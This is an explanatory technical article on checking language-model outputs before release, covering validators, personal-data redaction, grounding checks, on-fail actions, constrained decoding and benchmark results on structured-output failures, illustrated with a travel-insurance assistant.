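# Checking language-model outputs before release: validators, personal-data redaction, grounding checks and re-asking

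## What happens between a model's answer and the user

An output guardrail is software that inspects a language model's answer before anyone reads it, then releases, changes or blocks the answer. Most guardrails consist of several validators. Each validator runs one check on the output and returns pass or fail, often with a reason and sometimes with a corrected value. The application's response to a failure is called the on-fail action, and can be anything from logging the failure to asking the model again.

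Consider a travel insurer with an assistant on its website. A customer types that a suitcase never arrived and asks how much the insurer will pay. The model has never seen this insurer's policies, so the application first searches them and puts the passages it finds into the prompt. This is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, a guide to one of its checking services, describes as a way to let a model reason about private data or about events after its training. The prompt also holds the customer's question and the insurer's instructions: answer only from the passages, mention no other customer, and return JSON (a text format for structured data) with an answer, an amount and a quoted passage. The policy covers baggage up to €1,200 if the customer claims within 30 days. The model returns this:

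```json
{
  "answer": "You can claim up to €1,500 within 30 days, as Anna Berger did.",
  "amount": 1500,
  "quote": "We pay up to €1,200 for baggage if you claim within 30 days."
}
```

The amount is €300 too high. Anna Berger is another customer, whose claim note somebody had filed among the policy documents. The quotation is accurate, so a check that only searched the policy for the quoted words would pass the answer.

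Output checks run at the end of this path, but an application can also check earlier stages. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* for its open-source library NeMo Guardrails describes five stages in order and calls the rules at each stage "rails". Input rails inspect the customer's message before the model runs. Retrieval rails then filter the passages, and a good one might have dropped the stray claim note. Dialog rails steer the conversation, execution rails control any tools the assistant uses, and output rails allow, edit or block the finished response. Input and output rails are the most common, according to NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*.

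The checking software can be a library inside the application or a separate service. *Add NeMo Guardrails to a LangGraph agent on OpenShift AI* (Etikala, 2026) uses a proxy, a server between the user and the assistant, so that the developer does not have to change the assistant's code.

### Why an instruction in the prompt is not enough

The insurer had already instructed the model to keep to the policy and not to mention other customers. Such instructions make a good answer more likely but don't guarantee one. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the surrounding software picks one. Instructions and retrieved passages shift those probabilities, often very far, but they do not rule any token out. Botmonster Tech, in *Outlines stops your AI from ever writing broken JSON* (2026),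 points out that no step in this loop tests whether the text so far is valid JSON. The model usually gets the braces right because its training data included plenty of JSON. Always picking the most probable token removes the randomness, but errors can remain because the most probable token after "up to €" may be wrong.

Small failure rates are also hard to notice in development. If one answer in 200 breaks an instruction, a developer who tries the prompt on twenty questions has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. At the same rate, an assistant that answers 10,000 questions a day produces about 50 faulty answers. Etikala starts from the same distinction, that an agent can follow its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and still not be safe to put in front of users.

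Constrained decoding is a stronger remedy, but only for format errors. During generation, it blocks every token that would break the required format, so the JSON is guaranteed to be valid. The values can still be wrong, as Botmonster Tech notes. Under constrained decoding, the assistant could still have returned 1500, which is a valid number.

### What the checks look for, and what "grounded" means

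A format check compares the output with a schema, a machine-readable description of the output's required fields, types and limits. It needs no other information. The insurance answer passes if the schema requires only two pieces of text and a number.

Exposure of personal data is harder to define. Personal data, often called PII ("personally identifiable information"), is information that identifies a person, alone or combined with other details. Software can find the name Anna Berger in the answer, but whether the name is a leak depends on who is reading. If Anna Berger had asked the question, her name would be harmless. A name detector cannot distinguish her from another customer unless the application also supplies the customer's identity.

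The remaining property is whether the source supports the answer, and checking it requires the retrieved passages as well as the answer. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes a version that also takes the user's question, because it tests whether the answer is relevant. These checks generally work on claims, which are single factual statements taken from the answer. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* defines a claim as grounded if the supplied facts wholly entail it, so a partly supported claim counts as ungrounded. Its example is the claim that Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded Google in 1975, which fails because the year is wrong, even though the founders are correct.

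Google Cloud treats each sentence as one claim, so a single wrong detail makes the whole sentence fail. In another of its examples, the first sentence of an answer about the film *Titanic* correctly states that James Cameron directed it, and the second states that it starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet. Winslet was in the film but Pitt was not, so the second sentence gets no citation. The whole answer gets a support score of 0.54, compared with 0.99 for an answer with two correct sentences. The insurance assistant's sentence also fails under this rule, although its 30-day figure is correct.

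A grounding check compares an answer with the source documents, so a grounded answer can still be false if those documents are wrong or out of date. Suppose the insurer raised its baggage limit from €1,200 to €1,500 in January but left last year's policy in the search index. If the model answered €1,500, the check would flag the answer as ungrounded even though it was true, and correcting it to €1,200 would make it false. One of Microsoft's own examples is similar. A customer asks for the current interest rate, the model answers 5%, and the source gives 4.5% "as of July 2024". The expected correction gives the interest rate as 4.5% but omits the date, so the customer may still get the wrong rate even though the answer now matches the source.

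Vendors' wording tends to blur the difference between an ungrounded answer and a false one. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes ungrounded responses as those that are "factually inaccurate or add new information", and Microsoft's definition of ungroundedness includes the word "non-factual". Both products measure accuracy against the text that the application supplied. Microsoft therefore asks customers, in its list of best practices, to keep their sources accurate and up to date, which leaves customers responsible for whether those sources are true.

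### Counting a check's errors

Every one of these checks makes mistakes in two directions, and a single accuracy figure hides which. Suppose the insurer's staff read 10,000 of the assistant's answers and find 500 that contain a claim the policy does not support. They run a grounding check on the same answers and get these (invented) counts:

| | Check flags it | Check passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
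| Bad answers | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Good answers | 380 | 9,120 | 9,500 |
| Total | 780 | 9,220 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of bad answers that the check flags, here 400 of 500, or 80%. The miss rate is the remaining 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of good answers that the check wrongly flags, here 380 of 9,500, or 4%. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are bad, here 400 of 780, or about 51%, so nearly half the answers that someone reviews in the flagged pile will be fine.

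The escape rate, the share of released answers that are bad, is the number that matters most to customers. If the application withholds everything the check flags, it releases 9,220 answers, of which 100 are bad, for an escape rate of 1.1%. Without the check, the rate would be 5%.

Precision and escape rate depend on how often the model errs as well as on the quality of the check. Write *p* for the share of answers that are bad before checking, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate. Then

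escape rate = *pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

precision = *p*(1 − *m*) / (*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If the insurer switches to a better model that gets only 50 answers in 10,000 wrong and keeps the same check, the escape rate drops to about 0.1%. Precision also falls, from 51% to about 9%, because the check now catches 40 bad answers and stops 398 good ones. A check that was worth having with the old model may therefore become mostly a nuisance, even though its miss rate and false-alarm rate have not changed.

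Reviewing flagged answers reveals only precision, so measuring the miss rate requires reading a sample of the answers that passed. The escape rate above assumes that flagged answers are never released. If the application repairs them and releases the repaired versions, any bad repair counts as an escape.

Many checks, especially grounding checks, return a score, and the developer picks the threshold below which an answer fails. A stricter threshold lowers the miss rate but raises the false-alarm rate. To compare checks without fixing a threshold, researchers often report AUROC, the probability that a check scores a randomly chosen bad item as worse than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

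### Where the tools came from and what they offer

Software for these checks comes partly from earlier work on stored data. The main example is Presidio, an open-source toolkit that finds and masks personal data. An early version could scan data streams, cloud storage and databases such as MySQL and PostgreSQL. Its developers worked in Microsoft's Industry Solutions Engineering team, which builds software with customers and repeatedly encountered the problem of sensitive data across industries. Microsoft noted in the code repository that Presidio was not an official product. The current toolkit handles text, images and structured data. The maintainers warn in the documentation that automated detection is not guaranteed to find all sensitive data, and they advise users to add other protections.

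Guardrails AI, by contrast, began with language models. Its code repository dates from 29 January 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. Shreya Rajpal, Diego Oppenheimer, Safeer Mohiuddin and Zayd Simjee founded the company that year, according to AI Engineer's *Snowglobe* profile. Guardrails AI says its framework runs validators on a model's inputs and outputs, and helps developers get structured data from a model, either through the model's function-calling feature or by adding the schema to the prompt. For each validator, the developer chooses what happens when a check fails from the seven actions listed in Guardrails AI's *OnFail Actions*.

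This framework changed considerably in 2026, and older tutorials no longer match it. Developers used to install validators from the Guardrails Hub catalogue, and some validators ran their models on the company's servers. With version 0.11, Guardrails AI moved the validators to PyPI, the public index of Python packages, and announced that it would shut down the old registry and the hosted models on 6 August 2026. (AI Engineer's *Guardrails AI* profile gives 25 August.) Users must now run validators that depend on a model on their own machines. In September, the legal-AI company Harvey (2026) announced that it had acquired Guardrails AI and said the framework had more than 250,000 downloads a month.

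The checking software is also part of the supply chain and can be attacked. Debian's *CVE-2026-45758* entry records that an attacker published a malicious version of the Guardrails AI package, 0.10.1, on 11 May 2026. Researchers identified it within about two hours.

NeMo Guardrails seems to date from 2023, the same year as Guardrails AI, based on the earliest year in the copyright notice of NVIDIA's *User Guides*. Its distinctive feature is Colang, a language for scripting how a conversation may proceed. The ready-made checks in NVIDIA's *Guardrail Catalog* include detecting and masking personal data, fact-checking against evidence, and "self-checks", which prompt a language model to assess an input or an output. The library can also call other companies' checking services.

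The large cloud providers sell similar checks as services. Amazon Bedrock, the AWS platform for running models, has a guardrail product with six kinds of filter. Three are most relevant here: the sensitive-information filter, which AWS describes as probabilistic and which also accepts custom text patterns; the contextual grounding check; and Automated Reasoning checks. Automated Reasoning checks translate an answer into formal logic and test it against a policy written as rules. They became generally available in August 2025, and AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow a customer's rules. However, according to AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*, a verdict of "valid" covers only the claims that the service managed to translate. The checks only report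 their findings, so the application must act on them. In some types of request, the developer must also tag the text to be checked, and if the tags are missing, the service skips the check without raising an error.

On Microsoft's Foundry platform, the controls for groundedness and personal data were both still in preview in mid-2026. The groundedness control worked for models but not for agents. Microsoft notes that a developer can attach it to an agent's guardrail, but it has no effect there. Microsoft's separate groundedness service supports only English, and its automatic correction feature is also in preview.

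Google Cloud designed its grounding check to respond in under half a second, fast enough to run on every answer in a chat. One request can hold up to 200 source passages of 10,000 characters each. For personal data, Google has a separate product, Model Armor, which screens both prompts and responses. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, it also works for applications on other companies' clouds.

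Neither Amazon's six filters nor Microsoft's list of detectable risks includes checking an answer against a JSON schema. An insurer that bought either service would still need its own format validator.

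## Writing validators and choosing what happens when one fails

Software can easily catch the wrong amount in the insurer's answer, but the developer has to decide what to compare the amount with and what the customer should see afterwards. Guardrail frameworks keep these two decisions separate. Guardrails AI's *The Guard* describes a design centered on the guard, an object that the application calls instead of the model. The guard sends the messages to the model, runs the validators on the reply, and returns the raw output, the validated output and a flag showing whether validation passed. If the application has already called the model, it can pass the text to the guard for checking.

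A validator receives one value, which can be the whole output or a single field. It can also receive metadata at run time, which Guardrails AI's *Validators* uses to give a check its source texts. The insurer would pass the retrieved passages as metadata because they differ from question to question. Guardrails AI's *Validation* uses "error message" for the reason a check failed and "fix value" for the corrected value. A fail result can also include error spans, which give the start and end positions of the faulty text.

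### A validator for the baggage limit

This pseudocode checks the `amount` field against the policy:

```text
validator AmountInPolicy(value, metadata):
    limits = all euro amounts in metadata["policy_passages"]

    if value is in limits:
        return PASS

    return FAIL(
        error_message = "{value} is not in the policy, which gives {limits}.",
        fix_value     = the amount in limits, if there is exactly one
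    )
```

The policy passage contains one euro amount, €1,200, so the value 1500 fails and the fix value is 1200. If the passage also mentioned a €100 excess, the part of a loss that the customer pays, the validator would offer no fix, because the code cannot determine which amount answers the question. It would pass an answer of 100, which is in the policy but is not the limit, and reject a correctly calculated payout of €1,100. The result also depends on which passages the application supplies. If they included Anna Berger's claim note, and the note mentioned €1,500, the wrong amount would pass.

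The error message needs testing too, because the re-ask action sends it to the model. Guardrails AI's *Validator OnFail Actions* includes a sample validator that looks for two swear words. Its code deletes those words from the text before composing the message, so the output "damn you!" would produce a message that " you!" contains toxic language. The explanation below the code wrongly shows the message with the original text. Printing a few error messages before release is enough to find a mistake like this.

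### The seven on-fail actions

Suppose the insurer's website shows the sentence from the answer with the amount in large type below it, and only the validator above is running. The table compares the results of each action. The last column, based on Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation*, shows which actions support streaming, where the application sends the answer to the user in pieces while the model is still writing.

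| Action | What the guard does | What the customer sees | Streaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| noop | Logs the failure and returns the output unchanged | €1,500 in both places, unless the application checks the flag | Yes |
| exception | Raises an error | Whatever the application's error handler supplies | Yes |
| reask | Sends the model a new request that includes the error message | The model's new answer, after a delay | No |
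| fix | Replaces the value with the fix value | €1,500 in the sentence, €1,200 below it | No |
| filter | Removes the field that failed | €1,500 in the sentence, nothing below it | No |
| refrain | Returns no output | Nothing, unless the application supplies a message | No |
| fix_reask | Applies the fix, checks again, and re-asks only if the second check fails | €1,500 in the sentence, €1,200 below it | No |

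Fix, filter and fix_reask all leave the wrong amount in the sentence, because the validator checked only the number field. Fix_reask never re-asks here, because the corrected value, 1200, passes the second check. To repair the sentence too, the insurer would need a validator on the whole object, with a fix value that changes both fields.

The flag that reports whether validation passed does not show whether the software edited the answer. Guardrails AI's *Use on_fail actions* runs a personal-data check with the fix action on a sentence containing a name and an email address. The guard replaces both with placeholders and then reports that validation passed. To detect the edit, an application has to compare the raw output with the validated output.

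Filter is meant for structured output. On plain text it returns an empty response, just as refrain does.

Guardrails AI's *Guards* gives one new request per call as the default for reask. If the developer has described the output with a Pydantic model (a Python class that serves as the schema), the guard requests the whole object again, so the language model can correct the sentence too. The developer can set the guard to request only the failed values, but the sentence would then stay wrong. If the last re-ask fails, the guard still returns a result, but the flag is false and the output may be invalid, so the application needs a fallback.

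Guardrails AI's documentation is inconsistent about whether `fix` works with streaming. The main table lists the combination as unsupported, but *Handling Fix Results for Streaming in Guardrails* describes an algorithm that merges fixes from several validators during streaming. Anyone who depends on the combination should test it with the installed version.

Developers can also write their own action as a function. The function receives the failed value and the fail result, and its return value becomes the output. The insurer could use one to return a standard sentence with a link to the policy.

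### Exceptions, and how NeMo Guardrails differs

Before version 0.6.0 of the Guardrails AI framework, a validator with no stated failure action used `noop`. *Migrating to 0.6.0* explains that the default changed to `exception` because new users could not tell whether their validators were working. In an example of this problem from *Create Custom Validators*, the validator requires lowercase text and the model answers entirely in capitals. The guard still returns the capitals in a field named `validated_output`, and only a flag indicates the failure. A comment in *Use on_fail actions* still gives `noop` as the default, so setting the action explicitly is safer.

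Guardrails AI also recommends exceptions for complex applications. It considers re-asks and fixes useful in simple cases, but an exception lets the application's code handle each failure according to the type of error and the validators that failed. The insurer might allow one re-ask for a wrong amount, but withhold the answer and alert its privacy team when another customer's name appears. The developer must write and test the code for every case. If the code does not catch an exception, the customer may get an error page instead of an answer. OpenAI's guardrails library also raises an exception when a check fails, unless the developer suppresses it.

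NeMo Guardrails separates the decision from the response more clearly. Version 0.24.0 introduced its current system of explicit "allow", "block" and "transform" outcomes, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. A block outcome contains no refusal text, according to NVIDIA's *Rail Outcomes*. The runtime or a Colang script determines what the user reads. Under the older convention, a check could return just true or false, and "true" meant safe in some checks and unsafe in others. A developer who confused the two could release the answers the check was supposed to stop.

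Transform is roughly equivalent to fix, and block can serve as refrain or exception. None of the three outcomes involves re-asking the model. Transforms do not work on streamed output, so a redaction that works in an ordinary request would have no effect in a streaming one.

### Fixed rules and model-based checks

The baggage validator is deterministic, meaning it applies a fixed rule and always gives the same verdict on the same input. Other deterministic rules check whether a policy number matches a pattern, a number lies in a range, or a currency is on an approved list. A rule can also compare fields. If the insurer's answer listed the loss, the excess and the payout, code could check that the payout equals the loss minus the excess. PyPI lists ready-made Guardrails AI validators that check for valid URLs, valid SQL database queries and text of exactly two words.

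Model-based validators send the text to a trained classifier or to an LLM judge, a language model prompted to assess the output. They can check criteria that are hard to express in code. For example, "Another customer made the same claim last month" reveals something about another customer without naming anyone. A search for names would miss it, but a judge could catch it.

A judge takes more time and money. In NVIDIA's tutorial *Output Rails*, a short request to an employee-handbook assistant took 1.89 seconds and 504 tokens. The judge that checked the output took 0.46 seconds and 177 tokens, about a quarter of the time and a third of the tokens. The insurer's grounding check would probably use more, since the judge would have to read the policy passages as well as the answer.

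The same tutorial adds a word-list check that needs no model call. It blocks any answer containing "proprietary", so it blocked a harmless sentence about keeping the company's proprietary information confidential. The judge had allowed that sentence, but its instructions concerned offensive and harmful content, so the comparison does not show which method is more accurate. The word list would also pass an answer that described secret technology without using the word.

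Errors in a fixed rule are repeatable, which makes them easier to find and correct. According to a code comment in *Create Custom Validators*, the text "123" should pass the lowercase check, but the printed result is a failure because Python's test for lowercase requires at least one letter. The proposed fix value is also "123", so the fix action would replace the text with an identical copy, and fix_reask would go on to ask the model for an unnecessary correction. A unit test with this input would catch the error.

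A judge may give different verdicts on the same text. Developers often set its temperature to zero to make token selection less random, but some variation remains. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four judges choose the better of two answers, running each comparison ten times with identical inputs at temperature zero. Verdicts flipped at rates from 0.13% for the steadiest judge to 9.7% for the least steady. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, flipped about 40% of the time on the comparisons where it ever changed its verdict. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two older, smaller models and found that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

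These percentages may not apply to a guardrail, because choosing between two answers is a different task from passing or failing one. Even so, they make it risky to repeat a check until it passes. If a judge passes a particular bad answer 10% of the time, and the application accepts any pass in three independent attempts, the answer's chance of release rises to 27%.

The judge's own output can also be malformed. When Ayyagari asked for verdicts in free text, software could not parse about 24% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the later experiments enforced a structured format. A developer who uses a judge should also enforce a structured format and decide in advance what happens to an answer when its verdict is unreadable.

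### Deciding which checks to write

A prompt can suggest what to check, and its revision history can be more informative than the final version. A developer who adds "mention no other customer" to a prompt has probably seen the assistant mention one. In *SPADE*, Shankar, Li and colleagues (2024) present a method for generating validators, which they call assertions, from these revisions. They first studied 19 applications, each with three to 11 prompt versions, and classified the changes. Many were instructions to include something, leave something out or keep to a length, which are easy to turn into checks.

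SPADE shows a language model (GPT-4 in the original work) each prompt change and asks what criteria the change implies. It then asks the model to turn those criteria into Python functions, some of which call a model themselves. The generated functions needed scrutiny. For instructions such as "avoid unrelated ideas", an early version produced functions that searched the answer for phrases like "unrelated". An off-topic answer is unlikely to contain that word, so the check would miss most of the failures it was written to catch.

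The larger difficulty was that SPADE produced too many checks, sometimes more than 50 from a handful of prompt changes. An answer must pass all of them, so their false alarms accumulate. If *k* checks raise false alarms independently, each at rate *f*, then

combined false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

Ten checks with a false-alarm rate of 2% each would together flag about 18% of good answers.

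Shankar and colleagues measured this effect on nine applications, with about 75 labelled examples for each. When they kept every generated check, every good output failed at least one and was flagged. They then kept only the checks that individually flagged no more than 25% of good outputs. In an application that suggests outfits, 67 checks met that standard and together flagged 88% of the good outputs.

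SPADE therefore looks for a small set of checks that together catch at least a chosen share of the bad examples (60% in these tests) while flagging at most a chosen share of the good ones (25%). Because a small sample will not contain every kind of failure, the full version also tries to drop a check only if a selected one covers the same failures. For example, a check that the output is a list is unnecessary if a selected check requires a list of at least two items.

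Across the nine applications, this version selected about 14% fewer checks than the individual filter and lowered the false-alarm rate by about 21%. The cost in missed failures varied widely:

| Application | Method | Checks kept | Bad outputs caught | Good outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outfit suggestions | Individual filter | 67 | 97% | 88% |
| Outfit suggestions | SPADE | 40 | 62% | 22% |
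| Summaries of earnings calls | Individual filter | 37 | 100% | 67% |
| Summaries of earnings calls | SPADE | 26 | 98% | 21% |

For the earnings summaries, the selection removed most of the false alarms and missed almost no additional failures. For the outfits, it missed more than a third of the failures that the larger set had caught. Flagging a fifth of good answers would also be too much for most customer-facing services. The researchers selected and scored the checks on the same examples, so results on new outputs could be worse.

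A follow-up paper, *PROMPTEVALS* (Vir, Shankar and colleagues, 2025), presents 2,087 prompts with 12,623 criteria for checking their outputs. One prompt asks for a summary of a financial table with no more than five highlights. The researchers consider that limit a good criterion because the prompt states it and code can count the highlights. They reject "specific and not overly broad" as too vague to measure, and correct spelling as unrelated to the task. Small models trained on the collection beat GPT-4o at proposing criteria by about 21% on average. However, GPT-4o had generated the reference criteria from the prompts, with people reviewing samples, so the scores measure agreement with a reading of the prompt and don't show whether the checks catch the failures that actually occur.

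Working from the prompt alone also requires developers to know their standards before they see any outputs, and *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, 2024) found that they often don't. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading changes their criteria, which the paper calls "criteria drift". The insurer's staff might not realise that they object to answers quoting another customer's experience until they read the one about Anna Berger.

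More recent practical advice therefore starts with reading records of real conversations. *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) recommends collecting these records, writing free-form notes on what went wrong, and grouping the notes into types of failure. The developer then writes checks for those types. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) describes a tool that updates the list of failure types as a person annotates, and that searches earlier records for each new type, though a person still has to judge the examples. *Litmus* (2026) instead derives measures from an application's source code and its developers' stated aims, so the measures can cover steps that a prompt may not mention, such as retrieval and fallback rules.

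Reading answers before writing checks can miss rare errors, as can a short trial of a prompt. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Should I practice eval-driven development?*, generally advise against writing checks for imagined errors but make an exception for known constraints. The insurer already knows that it must not overstate a baggage limit or reveal another customer's claim, so it can write checks for both before launch and add others as its staff read real answers.

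## Checking format, and what a valid format leaves unchecked

Many Python developers write a schema as a Pydantic model, which can hold rules of their own as well as field types. This one describes the insurer's answer:

```python
import re
from pydantic import BaseModel, Field, model_validator

class ClaimAnswer(BaseModel):
    answer: str = Field(max_length=300)
    amount: int = Field(ge=0, le=5000)
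    quote: str = Field(min_length=10)

    @model_validator(mode="after")
    def amount_is_quoted(self):
        quoted = re.findall(r"€([\d,]*\d)", self.quote)
        if f"{self.amount:,}" not in quoted:
            raise ValueError("amount does not appear in quote")
        return self
```

The three field lines require text of at most 300 characters, a whole number from 0 to 5,000, and a quotation of at least ten characters. Pydantic can convert these lines into JSON Schema, a standard notation that other software can read. The function below them is a cross-field rule that the amount must match one of the euro amounts in the quotation. The assistant's original answer passes all three field checks but breaks this rule, because its amount is 1500 and its quotation contains €1,200.

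The rule only compares parts of the answer with each other. If the model had misquoted the policy as paying "up to €1,500", the answer would pass unless another check compared the quotation with the policy.

Verma shows in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) that some of Pydantic's defaults can surprise developers. Pydantic converts the text "1500" into the number 1500 and ignores extra fields, so it may accept an output that a stricter validator would reject. It also runs a cross-field rule only after every field has passed. If the insurer's answer were one character too long, Pydantic would report the length but not the wrong amount.

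### How constrained decoding applies a schema

Constrained decoding applies the schema during generation. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe a loop that the software repeats for every token:

1. Update the record of which part of the schema the text has reached.
2. Work out which tokens the schema allows next.
3. Let the model score every token in its vocabulary as usual.
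4. Remove the forbidden tokens and pick from the rest.

If *P*(*t*) is the model's probability for token *t*, and *Z* is the total probability of all the allowed tokens, then

constrained probability of *t* = *P*(*t*) / *Z* if *t* is allowed, and 0 otherwise

Suppose that after `"amount":` the model assigns a probability of 50% to a token that begins 1500, 30% to one that begins 1200, and 20% to a quotation mark, which would begin text. The schema requires a number, so the software blocks the quotation mark. The remaining probabilities add up to *Z* = 0.8, and dividing by *Z* raises them to 62.5% and 37.5%. The output will have the right type, but the wrong amount, 1500, is still more likely than 1200.

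Blocking a token can also cause an error. In a hypothetical example from Geng and colleagues, a model is about to write "89,000" where the format allows only digits. The software blocks the comma, and the model may then keep adding zeros until it has written 890000.

Constrained decoding cannot enforce `amount_is_quoted`, because JSON Schema cannot express this rule. In this schema, the model also writes the amount before the quotation, so there is not yet a quotation to check it against. JSON Schema also cannot express a rule that the payout must equal the loss minus the excess, so constrained decoding cannot enforce that rule either.

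JSON Schema can restrict a field to a list of permitted values if the developer knows the list in advance. A list of retrieved passages changes with every question. The application could build a new schema for each request, but some software takes too long to prepare one. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) measured preparation times of 4 to 8 milliseconds per schema with the XGrammar framework and an average of two to five seconds with Outlines. Restricting a field to a list also forces the model to choose a wrong value when the right one is missing, unless the schema lets it leave the field empty.

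When the list of valid answers is long, checking the answer afterwards may be more efficient. Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, describe a tool that can look up the model's answer in a dictionary and, if the answer is missing, ask the model again with a short list of candidates. They warn that an answer found in the dictionary can still be wrong in context.

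Support for JSON Schema also varies between implementations. Geng and colleagues tested six frameworks on about 10,000 schemas from real software. The table shows the share of schemas that produced valid output in two sets, one of simple function-call schemas and one of schemas with 100 to 500 fields each.

| Framework | Function calls | 100–500 fields |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 90% | 13% |
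| Guidance | 96% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 95% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 28% |
| Outlines | 95% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 9% |

OpenAI's service ran its own model, while the others ran a small Llama model, so its row is not directly comparable with theirs. It rejected most of the large schemas, but every output it produced for them was valid. Outlines mostly timed out. These results date from January 2025 and the software has changed since, but the kinds of failure are still worth testing for.

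A constrained-decoding framework may accept a schema but enforce only part of it, which is harder to notice than rejecting the schema outright. On the official JSON Schema test suite, XGrammar let through invalid output in 38 of the 45 test categories, and Guidance did so in one. An application that uses constrained decoding should therefore still run its ordinary validator on the result.

### What goes wrong when the schema is only in the prompt

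Many applications state the schema in the prompt, validate the reply and re-ask if it fails, instead of using constrained decoding. Verma tested this approach in August 2026 with nine OpenAI and Anthropic models. The main results cover 3,997 attempts, excluding small pilot runs and a trial of alternative prompts. The questions came from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, and FinanceBench, which covers company finances.

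Each question went through three steps: identify the people, places or organisations involved, gather facts about them, and write an answer. Every step had its own Pydantic schema. When a reply failed validation, the software sent the error back to the model and allowed up to three retries.

Overall, 28.2% of attempts failed, but Claude Haiku 4.5 accounted for 878 of the 1,126 failures. Excluding that model, the failure rate was 9.3%. The table covers the 3,364 attempts that used the main schemas. The other attempts tested looser versions of those schemas.

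| Model | Attempts | Failed | Most common failure, with its share of the model's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,329 | 66.1% | Code fence around the JSON (73%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 313 | 21.4% | Code fence around the JSON (61%) |
| GPT-4o | 250 | 16.0% | Returned the schema instead of data (73%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 178 | 15.7% | Field too long (64%) |
| GPT-4o mini | 242 | 13.6% | Text did not match a pattern (67%) |
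| GPT-5.6 Terra | 266 | 5.3% | Text did not match a pattern (86%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 265 | 4.9% | Field too long (77%) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 266 | 4.1% | Text did not match a pattern (73%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 255 | 3.5% | Text did not match a pattern (89%) |

GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o mini failed at similar rates but for three different reasons, so a developer could not tell from the rate alone what to fix. The shares in the last four rows are each based on only 9 to 14 failures.

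Code fences, the lines of three backticks that Markdown uses to mark the start and end of a block of code, caused 681 of the 1,126 failures, even though the prompt had told the models not to use them. Overlong fields caused 263 failures, and values that didn't match the required pattern caused 126. In another 38 cases the model returned the schema itself. The remaining 18 were mostly prose before the JSON or a value outside a fixed list.

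Some of these failures had more to do with the schema than with the model. One pattern required identifiers to begin with a lowercase letter, so it rejected `888_7th_avenue`, a sensible identifier that a GPT-5.6 model made from a street address. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote notes of 251 to 315 characters where the limit was 250. When Verma rechecked that model's 178 outputs against higher limits, failures fell from 28 to 10. The insurer should check the length of some real answers before it settles on a 300-character limit.

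The prompt left out one rule, on the format of identifiers in the final answer, so a model could discover it only by breaking it. The rule caused just four failures, but three of them ended GPT-4o mini's only incomplete run.

#### What the fences were hiding

Removing a code fence takes one line of code, but it often doesn't make the output valid. Verma removed the fences from all 681 outputs and validated them again. Only 327 (48.0%) passed, and nearly all of the other 354 had a field that was too long.

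The benefit depended heavily on the model. Removing the fence was enough for 37 of Claude Sonnet 5's 41 fenced outputs, but only 290 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 640.

Haiku 4.5's results also show how a hidden error can use up the retries. None of its 475 first attempts, counting each step separately, was valid, because every one had a fence. After the first error message, 240 of the 475 second attempts passed, while 165 still had fences. No later attempt had a fence. In the end, 451 of the 475 cases produced a valid output and 24 ran out of retries.

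All 24 ended with a field that was too long. In each case, the same field had already exceeded its limit in the first attempt, but a JSON parser stops at the first backtick of a code fence, so the error message reported only invalid JSON. In 23 of the 24 cases, the second attempt also had a code fence and produced the same kind of message. The schema in the prompt included the limit from the start, but no error message identified the overlong field until after the third attempt, with one retry left.

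The obvious remedy is to remove the fence, validate what is inside, and put any errors in the retry message. Verma recommends this but did not test it. It would have changed 354 of the 1,101 retry messages in the study, but it is unknown how many more outputs would have passed. The study also had no retries without error messages, so its results cannot separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of trying again.

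The repairs also required many extra attempts. Haiku 4.5 completed 142 of its 166 runs and used 9.4 attempts per completed run, when three would have been enough if every step had passed the first time.

Verma worked alone, writing the schemas, the software that classified the failures and the labels used to check that software. In a blind check, Verma's labels matched the software's on 69 of 100 failures. Verma attributes many of the disagreements to the difficulty of judging by eye whether a long field exceeds its limit. The study covers only schemas stated in prompts, and both companies have since released newer models, so the rates are a poor guide to what a current model will do. Hidden errors are still likely to go unreported with newer models, since any parser that stops at a fence will report only the fence.

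### Valid answers with wrong values

Verma did not check whether the valid outputs were correct. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) measured both validity and correctness in *The Structured Output Benchmark*. They gave 21 models a source text, a question and a JSON schema, and compared every field of the output with a reference answer. An output that did not match the schema scored zero. The table shows the model with the most accurate values for each kind of source.

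| Source | Model | Outputs that passed the schema | Correct field values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% |
| Scanned documents | Gemma 4 31B | 99.5% | 67.2% |
| Meetings | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% |

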